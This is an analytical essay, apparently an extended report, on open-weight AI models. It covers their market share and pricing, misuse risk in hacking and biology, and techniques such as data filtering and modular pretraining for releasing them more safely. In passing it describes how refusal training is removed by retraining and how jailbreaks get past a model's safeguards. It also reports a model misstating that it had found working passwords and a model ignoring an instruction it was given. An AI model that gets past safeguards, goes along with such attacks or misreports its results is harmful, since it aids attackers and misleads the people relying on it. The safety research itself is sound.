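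Closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones in that study. If open models process a share *s* of all tokens, their share of the revenue should be s ÷ (s + 6(1 − s)). That is 4% when *s* is 20%, and nearly 8% when *s* is a third. Mozilla's two figures therefore don't seem to describe the same period or data. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* quotes Mozilla's report as giving 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue, which is consistent with this formula.

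Both figures cover only part of AI use. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for model access through an API. Nagle and Yue left out chatbot subscriptions, models that customers had trained further, and models run on customers' own machines.

Vercel, which sells a similar connecting service, has published newer figures. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) counts only four open-weight developers, all Chinese, and values each request at the developer's list price. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) covers the same service into August.

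| Who reported it | Service and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter, average in a 2025 study | 20% | About 4% |
| Vercel | Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Constellation Research | Vercel, 22 August 2026 | 62% | Not reported |

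The July figures imply that other models cost about six times as much per token as the open ones, the same ratio that Nagle and Yue found. The August figure is for one record day, but open models handled about half of Vercel's tokens over the previous two months.

These services attract programmers who want to change models easily, so their data probably overstates how common switching is elsewhere. Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, found that 6.1% of the businesses paying for AI in July paid for a platform that hosts open models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). That figure leaves out businesses that run models themselves, but it suggests that most American companies have not moved to open models.

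Open developers' low share of revenue is partly good for customers, who pay less, but it makes it harder for the developers to fund future models from sales. Those that can't will need money from a government, a chip company or a richer part of their own business, and whoever provides it will have some say in what they release.

### Can an unused alternative lower prices?

Supporters reply that open models do not need a large market share to restrain closed developers. Suppose a hospital pays $6 to produce its letters with a closed model and could pay $1 with an open one. It will stay only if getting better answers and avoiding the trouble of switching are together worth at least $5 to it. If the provider raises the price to $9, some hospitals will leave, and a provider that expects this may not raise the price. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*,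 calls open models a "competitive floor" that restrains prices.

The price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 has fallen from $20 to $0.40 in three years. Mozilla credits open-weight models with most of the drop. But better chips, more efficient software and competition among the closed developers also pushed prices down, and the figures do not separate these causes.

The average price per token on Vercel's service fell by 13.6% in July 2026 because customers moved to cheaper models. With June's mix of models, the average would have stayed about flat, and the closed developers' own prices hardly changed. DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from less than 1% in April to a quarter in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40% to 11%. Some of the cheap models were closed, including GPT-5-Nano, which accounted for 85% of OpenAI's growth in July.

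Open models had little visible effect at the expensive end of the market. Anthropic received 65% of the spending but processed 30% of the tokens. Its average token cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's in July, up from 3.4 times in June, partly because Claude Fable 5 was available again. Changing models on Vercel takes one line of code, so most customers who paid this premium could easily have switched. They apparently thought that no cheaper model could do the work. Vercel earns money from customers who use many models, but the report is unlikely to be biased toward open ones, since it stresses Anthropic's success.

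The evidence supports a limited version of the reply. An open model protects a hospital that needs discharge letters written, because several models can write them and the hospital can switch. It gives much less protection to a company that needs the best programming agent. That could change, since customers had only just begun to choose Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 for this kind of work in July. On Vercel, most of K3's use in its first weeks was new work, and little of it came from older Kimi models.

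Nagle and Yue estimate that if open models disappeared and their users had to buy closed ones, those users would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year. That is 1% to 3.5% of the $35.1 billion they use as the size of the market. They assume that closed developers would keep their prices the same after losing their cheapest competitors, so the estimate leaves out the effect on prices that Nagle describes.

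The study found that customers could have saved a much larger sum, about $24.8 billion in 2025, by switching to open models wherever one cost less and scored higher on standard tests than the closed model they were using. Customers often paid for the closed model anyway. Some may have had good reasons, since open models tend to do worse in private tests than in public ones. Nagle also mentions habit, trust in familiar companies, worries about China and the legal assurances that closed providers can offer. A hospital, for example, may pay extra for a supplier it can hold to a contract.

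Running an open model also takes work. In a survey for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into a product or service that people relied on, compared with 63% for closed models. At large companies the figures were 57% and 73%. Those who had given up on open models mostly blamed the difficulty of connecting and maintaining them. A skilled team can still save money with open models. According to Carey, the payments company Stripe cut the cost of running models by 73% when it moved to open models on vLLM, a free program for serving them. Part of that saving must have come from efficiency, because Stripe needed only a third as many processors as before.

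### Control through the harness

Customers who can easily change models may still be locked in by the harness, the software around the model. Krikorian thinks control over AI is moving to this software. In Mozilla's research, changing the harness sometimes affected performance more than changing the model.

Suppose the hospital buys an agent that prepares discharge letters. The harness controls which records the model can open, saves doctors' corrections, and requires approval before sending anything. After two years it holds thousands of corrections that show how each department likes its letters. The hospital can replace Claude with Kimi K3 in an afternoon. But if the company that sells the harness keeps the corrections in a form that no other product can read, the hospital would have to start again if it left. The company could then raise its price or refuse to work with K3, and the hospital's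 right to download the weights would be little help.

The harness also determines what happens when nobody is paying attention. Mozilla reports that users approve an agent's requests by default up to 93% of the time. If the hospital's doctors do the same, the harness's settings will matter more than their approval, whichever model is running.

Cursor's users depended on this layer too, since they nearly lost OpenAI's models there only because the tool had a new owner.

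Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it has a reason to say that the contest has moved to a layer where openness can still win. O'Reilly's *Why open source matters for AI* suggests keeping the model, the harness and the customer's own information separate so that the customer can replace each one. Open-source harnesses such as Goose and Pi already exist. Open weights alone do not determine whether a customer keeps control of its information. A hospital could keep control of its doctors' corrections by using an open-source harness with a closed model, or lose that control by running an open model inside a closed harness.

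### The view that both camps protect corporate power

Some critics see the choice between open and closed models as a distraction. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, an opinion article for the left-wing site Truthout, Scott (2026) compares July's open-weights letter with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published four days later. Employees of the leading AI companies organised the second letter, and more than 1,300 people signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to slow the development of the most advanced models.

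Scott expects the two letters to lead to the same two-tier arrangement, although their aims seem opposed. AI would spread through society while a few companies stayed in charge of the most advanced systems. The first letter would put customisable models into more workplaces and public services. The second could make those few companies indispensable, because governments would rely on them to define the dangers and help write the rules.

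Neither letter would change who owns the chips or who decides what to train next, so Scott has a point about ownership, but he gives too little weight to what customers gain. A hospital that can keep its model, change hosts and refuse a price rise is much better off than one that can't, even if Nvidia gets paid either way. This is still only a buyer's power, though. It belongs to organisations with the money and staff to use it, and a hospital's copy of K3 gives its patients no say in what Moonshot builds.

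A publicly funded model such as the Swiss one addresses more of his complaint, because a public body chose the data and paid for the training. It still depends on chips from one of a few companies, and a government can cut the budget for the next model.

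## How much does open release add to the risk of misuse?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, including criminals who hack hospitals for money. But a gang that downloads Kimi K3 for an attack might have carried it out anyway, using a closed model or ordinary hacking tools. Open release adds only the harm that would not have happened otherwise, and that harm is hard to measure.

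### What a developer gives up

Amodei's reply to the July letter, published by Anthropic, gives three reasons why open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones: safeguards are very hard to put on them, their use is hard to monitor, and they cannot be withdrawn after release.

Open release weakens safeguards because some of them are in the weights. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into a stranger's computer. That training adjusts the weights, so a person who has the weights can adjust them again until the model stops refusing. AISI says people can often reverse this kind of training easily. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less and still did most of its normal work.

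Attackers may not need to alter the model. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude with its safeguards switched on. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a rival's, and Amazon's researchers had found a different way past Fable's safeguards in June. Anthropic responded that month by adding a filter on its servers, but attackers who run GLM-5.3 on their own machines can leave such a filter out.

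Monitoring matters because many harmful projects consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. A question about how a login page works could come from a student, but a provider that sees the same account ask hundreds of questions about one hospital's network has reason to investigate. If an attacker runs the model locally, nobody else sees the questions. A company that hosts GLM-5.3 for paying customers can still log and filter their requests, so whether monitoring is possible depends on where the model runs.

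The third difference is that a mistake at release is permanent. People can make a released model more dangerous by training it further or giving it a better harness, so a test on the day of release may understate what it will eventually be able to do. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them. The danger can also fall over time, because a model that finds a certain kind of flaw becomes less useful to attackers once software companies have fixed those flaws.

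*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, adds that a closed provider can refuse to serve a customer, while anyone can download an open model anonymously. It criticises Amodei and other forecasters for proposing defences that work only if attackers cannot get the weights. It also describes open-source software as one of humanity's most valuable public goods and does not call for regulation yet.

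### Marginal risk in six questions

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to work out how much harm a release adds. Most of them worked at universities or non-profits, though a few worked for Meta, Hugging Face or GitHub, which benefit from openness. Their method has six steps, which someone worried about GLM-5.3 and hospitals could turn into these questions:

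1. Who might do what? For example, a gang with some programming skill might use the model to break into a hospital and lock its records until the hospital pays.
2. How much of this would happen without open models? Gangs were attacking hospitals long before anyone could download a capable model.
3. How well do existing defences work? The hospital may have good backups, or it may be years behind on software updates.
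4. What evidence is there that the open model adds anything? A fair test compares the gang's results with what it could do using closed models and ordinary tools.
5. How easily can defenders deal with the added risk? They might use the same model to find the hospital's weaknesses first.
6. What does the answer assume? It might depend on the gang having a suitable server, or on the hospital having staff to fix what the model finds.

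Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse skipped some of these steps. Some studies warned about dangerous biological advice without checking what people could learn from a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, but considerable risk in producing sexual images of real people without their consent. Open image generators had made such pictures easy to produce, and defences against them were poor.

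Their judgement about hacking is more than two years old, from a time when no open model could carry out a long attack. The questions are still useful, though Bengio and colleagues object that small additions to risk can accumulate. If each new open model made attackers 5% more effective than the one before, ten releases would make them 63% more effective (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added very little.

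This happens because each developer compares its new model with what already exists, including earlier releases. A regulator could avoid the problem by comparing every new model with what attackers could do in a fixed year. But it would then have to decide who was responsible for a total increase in risk that no single developer had caused.

### What GLM-5.3 can do in tests

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that breaking into a computer takes two steps. The attacker finds a weakness in a program, then builds an exploit, which is code that uses the weakness to do something useful, such as running the attacker's own commands. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks was one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing it to everyone.

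Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, published on 29 September 2026, measured that second ability. It used ExploitBench, in which a model is given a known vulnerability and has to produce a complete, working exploit. The vulnerabilities were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites, and Anthropic ran the tests on isolated machines. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

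GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt is independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.122 × 0.878 ÷ 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 ÷ 410), or about 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from GLM-5.3 being about 3 points better to Mythos Preview being about 6 points better. The difference is well within sampling error, so the test does not show which model is better. It also does not show that they are equally good, because at the upper end of the interval Mythos Preview would succeed about one and a half times as often as GLM-5.3. The calculation is only approximate, since attempts on the same vulnerability tend to succeed or fail together.

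Anthropic, which sells a rival product, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, from April, rather than with the stronger Mythos 5 it had released in June. That choice made GLM-5.3 look close to the frontier. Z.ai profits if its model looks capable, but it still put GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. Nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results when Baptista and Chen wrote about them for Reuters. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 was more than four times the score Anthropic gave the same model, so the two companies must have run or scored the test differently.

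| Who tested GLM-5.3 | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Exploits for known flaws in Chrome | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of a program, 100 tasks | 4% | Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2: none |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench, as Z.ai ran it | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78% |
| Irregular | Attacks with several stages | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |

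The official American assessment was less alarming than Anthropic's. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but put it well below the best American models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI estimated the lag at about four months. As an American agency, CAISI would have little reason to understate a Chinese threat.

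Irregular, which tests models for leading AI companies, tested GLM-5.3 on attacks with several stages. The model moved between machines on simulated networks and did not refuse any of the offensive tasks. No open-weight model had done as well in Irregular's tests, though the best closed models had done far better in their tests. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that in another test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to copy code from memory, but it did. A model that relies on remembered code may do worse against a hospital's own software, which it has never seen.

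One of Anthropic's smaller experiments may be more worrying for the hospital. Researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including one recently disclosed in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours. This cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. A hospital that takes a month to install the fix for an announced flaw is exposed for that month. But Anthropic's security researchers did the human part of the work, and a beginner might have needed much longer or failed.

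These tests also leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI's simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The tests show that an open model can do parts of an attack that used to need an expert, but not how many more attacks will succeed.

### What recorded attacks can show

In August 2026, researchers at Dream, a company that sells cyber defence to governments, found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. But "open-source agents" can refer to the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. An open harness can run a closed model, so the case is only weak evidence about open weights.

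The best-known case of misuse involved a closed model. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, described how a group used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic believed the Chinese state was behind the group. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The attackers had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that turned out not to work. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

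Anthropic had already reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and demand money from them. Safeguards and logs did not prevent either campaign, though Anthropic eventually discovered both.

Investigators can sometimes identify the open model an attacker used. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malicious software that sent requests to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The software used a hosted copy of the model through Hugging Face, so its code showed where the requests were going. An attacker who had run Qwen on a private server and copied the answers across would have left much less evidence.

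This makes it hard to compare the two kinds of model by counting recorded attacks. Suppose criminals misuse closed models and local models 100 times each in a year. Providers discover 20 of the closed-model cases from their logs. Investigators identify the model in only two of the local-model cases, from traces on the victims' computers. The public record would show ten times as much misuse of closed models, even though both were misused equally often.

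Bengio and colleagues state that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in attacks, based on security analyses by AI companies. Those companies can see only what happens on their own services, and they choose what to publish. A documented case can show what an attacker managed to do with a model, but a lack of cases involving local models does not show that those models are safe.

Hospitals, insurers and the police would notice a large rise in successful attacks whatever model the attackers used. Such a rise would be better evidence than a list of cases, but it would not show how much of the increase came from open models.

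### Did logging keep attackers away?

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who has worked on AI security at Meta, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that logs had been preventing attacks as well as helping people investigate them. He wrote the article in June 2026, shortly after Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

Saxe says attackers once faced three problems when using a leading model. They had to keep opening fake accounts as the provider closed them, they had to persuade the model to help, and the provider kept a record. A later investigation could use that record to uncover their methods, goals and targets, which could ruin years of work for a professional group. He thinks this risk was serious enough to limit how much attackers used AI agents after the agents improved sharply in late 2025.

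He thought GLM-5.2 removed all three problems. It was the first open-weight model that many people considered good enough for long tasks, and an attacker could run it privately on a single server. He expected criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords and malicious software.

A consultant at GuidePoint Security said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. This is some evidence of interest in misuse, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the model in an attack.

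Saxe does not prove that logging held attackers back. They may instead have been slow to learn a new tool, as many businesses were. The group in the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude despite the logs. But that campaign also supports his argument, because Anthropic identified the targets and publicly described the methods, which is the exposure he says attackers want to avoid.

Running a large model privately also has drawbacks. A reader who replied to Saxe was surprised that criminals had not used DeepSeek's V4 models more, and suggested that big models were hard to set up and that using someone else's servers meant being monitored. A criminal hosting service would remove the need for setup, but its customers would have to trust other criminals not to keep logs, blackmail them or work for the police. Private use will become more attractive as smaller models improve, because a gang will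 then need only a cheap computer.

### The race between attackers and defenders

Saxe thinks attackers will have open models even if governments ban them, so he does not argue for a ban. He wants the best models, including closed ones like Mythos, to reach as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get access too. He points out that a closed provider can at least watch for misuse.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a much smaller group of selected defenders through Project Glasswing, starting on 7 April 2026. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this approach "differential access". The group included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not OpenAI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*. Fasano and colleagues say the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities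 in critical software before attackers had a similar model.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. If GLM-5.3 is as good as Anthropic says, the partners had a little under five months, which was enough time to fix many of the flaws. The fixes protect everyone who installs them, including hospitals that are not part of Glasswing. A ban on open models would have given defenders more time only if attackers had obeyed it.

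After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, test that it does not break anything, and send it to customers, who then have to install it. A hospital may have a scanner that runs only on old software, or one technician who looks after hundreds of machines. That technician has to worry about every way in, though an attacker needs only one. Better models can help people find flaws and write fixes faster, but they help much less when a hospital cannot take a machine out of use to update it.

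The advantage also went first to companies that already had large security teams. An open model may be more useful to a small hospital or to a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that in tests by the security company Semgrep, even GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding certain kinds of flaws. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offers to scan open-source projects. This is good publicity for Z.ai, but it also gives maintainers a service that Anthropic did not offer to everyone.

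The abilities that open models have may also help defenders. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit for it, but a defender can often fix the flaw without building one. If Z.ai's own scores are right, GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, so open models are strongest at the work defenders need most. But defenders do sometimes build exploits, to check that a flaw is real or to convince a manager that it is urgent.

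In July, Hugging Face's investigators, who were not in any special programme, switched to GLM-5.2 after Claude refused their requests. A provider could approve emergency teams in advance, but most hospitals will not know they need approval until someone has broken into their systems.

Saxe also observed that since Mythos appeared, defenders had fixed newly discovered bugs far faster than attackers had exploited them. But he wrote this before GLM-5.3 existed, and the comparison leaves out attackers who keep a flaw secret. Nobody has a good count of how many attacks open models have prevented or caused, so neither Amodei nor the letter's signatories can show whether they have prevented more than they have caused. The added risk of hacking probably depends less on the release of any one model than on how quickly ordinary organisations install fixes.

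### What the biology evidence shows

People worry more about biological weapons because a single attack could kill a very large number of people. The worst fear is that a model could guide an untrained person through work that used to require an expert. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help beginners with such weapons.

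Models do well on written tests of the relevant knowledge, though answering questions is different from doing the work by hand. The February essay quotes Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who reported that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, compared with 60% for human experts. On another test, the best closed models could outperform virologists on questions about problems in the laboratory.

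*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 beginners, run from June to August 2025. One group could use language models and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus.

About four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group, which had no models. The model group did better on four of the five separate tasks. For example, 68.8% of the model group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but chance could explain this difference too. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

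The trial is reassuring about beginners working with models from mid-2025, but so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also did not test what a trained biologist could do with a model. The models are now more than a year old, and open models trail closed ones by months, so people can now download models at least as capable as many of those in the trial. Nobody has published a similar laboratory trial with models from 2026.

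OpenAI studied this risk more directly before it released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. This is a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses dangerous requests, because a serious attacker would modify it first.

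The altered gpt-oss still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. It added only slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open models. OpenAI decided to publish the weights based on these results. This decision relied on the marginal-risk argument, and Bengio and colleagues' objection applies to it, because gpt-oss then became part of the baseline against which the next release would be judged.

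Amodei thinks biology differs from hacking because defence is much slower. He worries that a sufficiently capable model might help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting people from it would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and distributed Covid-19 vaccines. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time.

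This is a good reason for treating the two risks differently. It does not show that any current model can do what he fears, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that laboratory work was still a serious obstacle in 2025. Some defences do not depend on controlling models. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer has used. But these defences have to be working before an attack, since there would be little time to build them afterwards.

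On the evidence so far, open models have increased the risk of hacking by an unknown amount, and the added risk in biology is probably small but could grow before anyone measures it.

### Waiting for a first small disaster

Scott Alexander expects open models to cause serious harm eventually, but he would wait for it to happen before trying to ban them. In his post on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the public hates making sacrifices to prevent a disaster and then reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after one. He gives the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face incident as examples. People who call for early action therefore use up a great deal of political goodwill and usually lose. He thinks they should do it only when the first warning would come too late.

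In his view, a takeover by a superintelligent AI is a danger of that kind, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks hacking is different, because if criminals use open models to cause billions of dollars of damage, the government will act long before the internet collapses. He expects biological attacks to follow a similar course. Most past attackers were bad at it, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so the first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one. He expects even that to cause a panic and a ban.

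He raises the main objection himself, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one while the effect is still small. As a rough illustration, going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every four months, that would take three years. If people attempted such attacks once every five years on average, the chance of at least one attempt in those three years would be 1 − e^(−3/5), or about 45%. With a doubling every two months, it would be about 26%. Nobody knows the real rates, but on these assumptions, more likely than not, no attempt would come early enough to serve as a warning.

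Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should be enough to get people's attention. The second answer seems stronger, because hacking is common and its effects appear quickly. But a government frightened by hacking might respond only with rules about hacking, such as requiring hospitals to install updates faster, and do nothing about models that help with biology.

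Even an early biological attack might not be small. Anthrax sent through the post, Alexander's example, does not spread from person to person, so an attack that is twice as effective kills about twice as many people. With a contagious virus, the outbreak dies out if each infected person infects slightly fewer than one other on average, but it can keep growing if each infects slightly more than one. A small improvement in an attacker's ability could therefore cause a pandemic rather than a handful of cases.

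The plan also depends on people finding out that a model was involved. If an attacker uses a local model, no provider has a log, and the police might never learn where the attacker got the advice. The public could then blame something else for the small disaster Alexander is waiting for.

If people did recognise it after an attack with an open model, a government could ban new releases, but it could not recall the model the attackers had used or any stronger ones that people had downloaded since. Waiting for an attack before banning releases is a reasonable gamble for hacking, because hospitals could recover from most attacks by hackers with such a model, but it is a much worse gamble for a contagious disease. Alexander accepts in his post that his plan might go badly wrong and could even destroy the world.

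## Can open models be released more safely?

Alexander's gamble would be less dangerous if developers could make open models safer before publishing them. They can try several measures, from choosing the training data to choosing who gets the model first. A closed developer can add a filter after a mistake, as Anthropic did in June, but an open developer needs measures that work before release or that outsiders can't easily undo. Some of these measures also leave the developer deciding who may use what, the power that supporters of openness wanted to spread.

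### Leaving dangerous text out

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests for dangerous information it has already learned, so an attacker only has to get it to stop refusing. If the developer removes dangerous text from the data before training, the model learns much less of that information.

Researchers at AISI, EleutherAI (a non-profit that publishes open models) and other institutions tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on all of this text. For others, a filter first picked out documents containing suspicious biological terms, and a small sorting model then selected which of those to remove.

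To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects.

An attacker would need a lot of text to repeat this, since 300 million tokens is roughly 3,000 books. But that is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so a well-funded attacker could use much more. The researchers measured the models' knowledge with questions, and a model that answers them badly might still help someone in a laboratory.

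The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers, so this is partly their account of their own method. They also warn that a developer may not discover that a filter was badly designed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

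Filtering training data does not always work. OpenAI's filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, according to Casper and colleagues, who suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot. They think filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. It has done little to make models more polite or to remove knowledge of very narrow topics. A model trained without text about a virus can still use a paper about it that someone pastes into the conversation or that the model finds with a search tool.

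Biology may suit filtering better than hacking does. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open models and sells a service for retraining them, gives a plausible reason in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Much of biology consists of particular findings, such as which reagent works under which conditions, that a model cannot easily work out for itself. In hacking, fixing a flaw takes mostly the same knowledge as exploiting it.

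Filtering GLM-5.3's original training text would not have removed the tasks that taught it to exploit flaws, because those tasks came later. Z.ai made the model by training GLM-5.2's base model further, and wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during that later training. Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended, according to The Batch's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

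Filtering restricts users relatively little. The developer decides once, for everyone, and nobody has to prove who they are. A hospital's infectious disease team might find that the model lacks information about a virus they treat, but they could give it the relevant papers. The team may not know what is missing, though, because developers often don't publish how much they filtered out.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

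Some researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove. In one method, the training algorithm repeatedly trains a temporary copy of the model to misbehave, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well on it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the aim is to make removing the safeguards cost nearly as much as training the model again. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which earns money from the models the framework would govern.

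So far, attackers can usually defeat the safeguards on open models. A related technique called unlearning tries to erase dangerous knowledge after training, but often only hides it. Tse and colleagues cite a study that broke leading unlearning methods by training the model on as few as ten examples, none of them related to the forbidden subject. Attackers who want harmful examples can prompt the model to produce them instead of writing their own. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make undoing it slow and expensive.

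More durable safeguards would also help people with no bad intentions. A hospital that trains an open model on its own discharge letters may accidentally weaken the model's refusals, as researchers have shown can happen with ordinary training data. But retraining is one of the main reasons for having the weights, and a model that resisted all of it would be useless to the hospital. The developer therefore has to decide which changes to hinder.

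### Keeping one part back

Filtering removes dangerous knowledge from every copy of a model, including those vaccine researchers use. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to confine that knowledge to a part of the model that a developer could remove. Most of them work at AE Studio, a technology company, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

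A method called GRAM adds a small group of weights to each layer of the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both its ordinary weights and its virology weights to predict the next token. The algorithm then adjusts mostly the virology weights, and sometimes leaves the ordinary ones unchanged. When the model trains on ordinary text, the algorithm occasionally switches on one of the added groups at random, so that the model works well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology weights, which removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

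Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting the group of weights for a subject removed the model's knowledge of it nearly as well as never training on that subject. Retraining the model on malicious data then restored little of the ability, but the same attack restored almost all of it when they had used an unlearning method instead of deleting weights.

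One training run can produce many versions of the model this way. Each of the four subjects can be in or out, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions, and a developer using filters would need 16 separate runs to make them all. The method also held up better than filtering in a test where half the training text had no subject labels, which is encouraging because nobody can label the whole internet correctly.

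Roland and colleagues found that the results improved with model size, up to the largest model they trained, which had 5 billion weights. They scored each model by how far through its training a normal model of the same size would have been when it did equally well on the deleted subject. Larger models lost more of the subject on that scale, but they still contained more knowledge of it than smaller ones did, and an attacker cares about the absolute amount.

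Kimi K3 is 560 times larger than the biggest of these models. Roland and colleagues also haven't worked out how to teach a GRAM model to follow instructions, a step every chatbot needs, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. In his July reply to the open-weights letter, Amodei called the method a promising way to make open models safer (Anthropic). That was a fair description of early research, but nobody could have used the method to release K3.

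If the method did work on large models, the developer could publish a model without its virology weights and keep those for approved laboratories, much as Anthropic sells Fable to everyone and reserves Mythos for chosen partners. A hospital would own the published part permanently, which is better than renting the whole model, but it would have to apply for the rest.

### Testing what an attacker would make

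Since safeguards may not last, a developer also needs to know what its model can do without them. Before releasing two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines retrained versions of them to comply with harmful requests and tested those versions' knowledge of weapons and hacking. They were no more dangerous than open models already available. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release.

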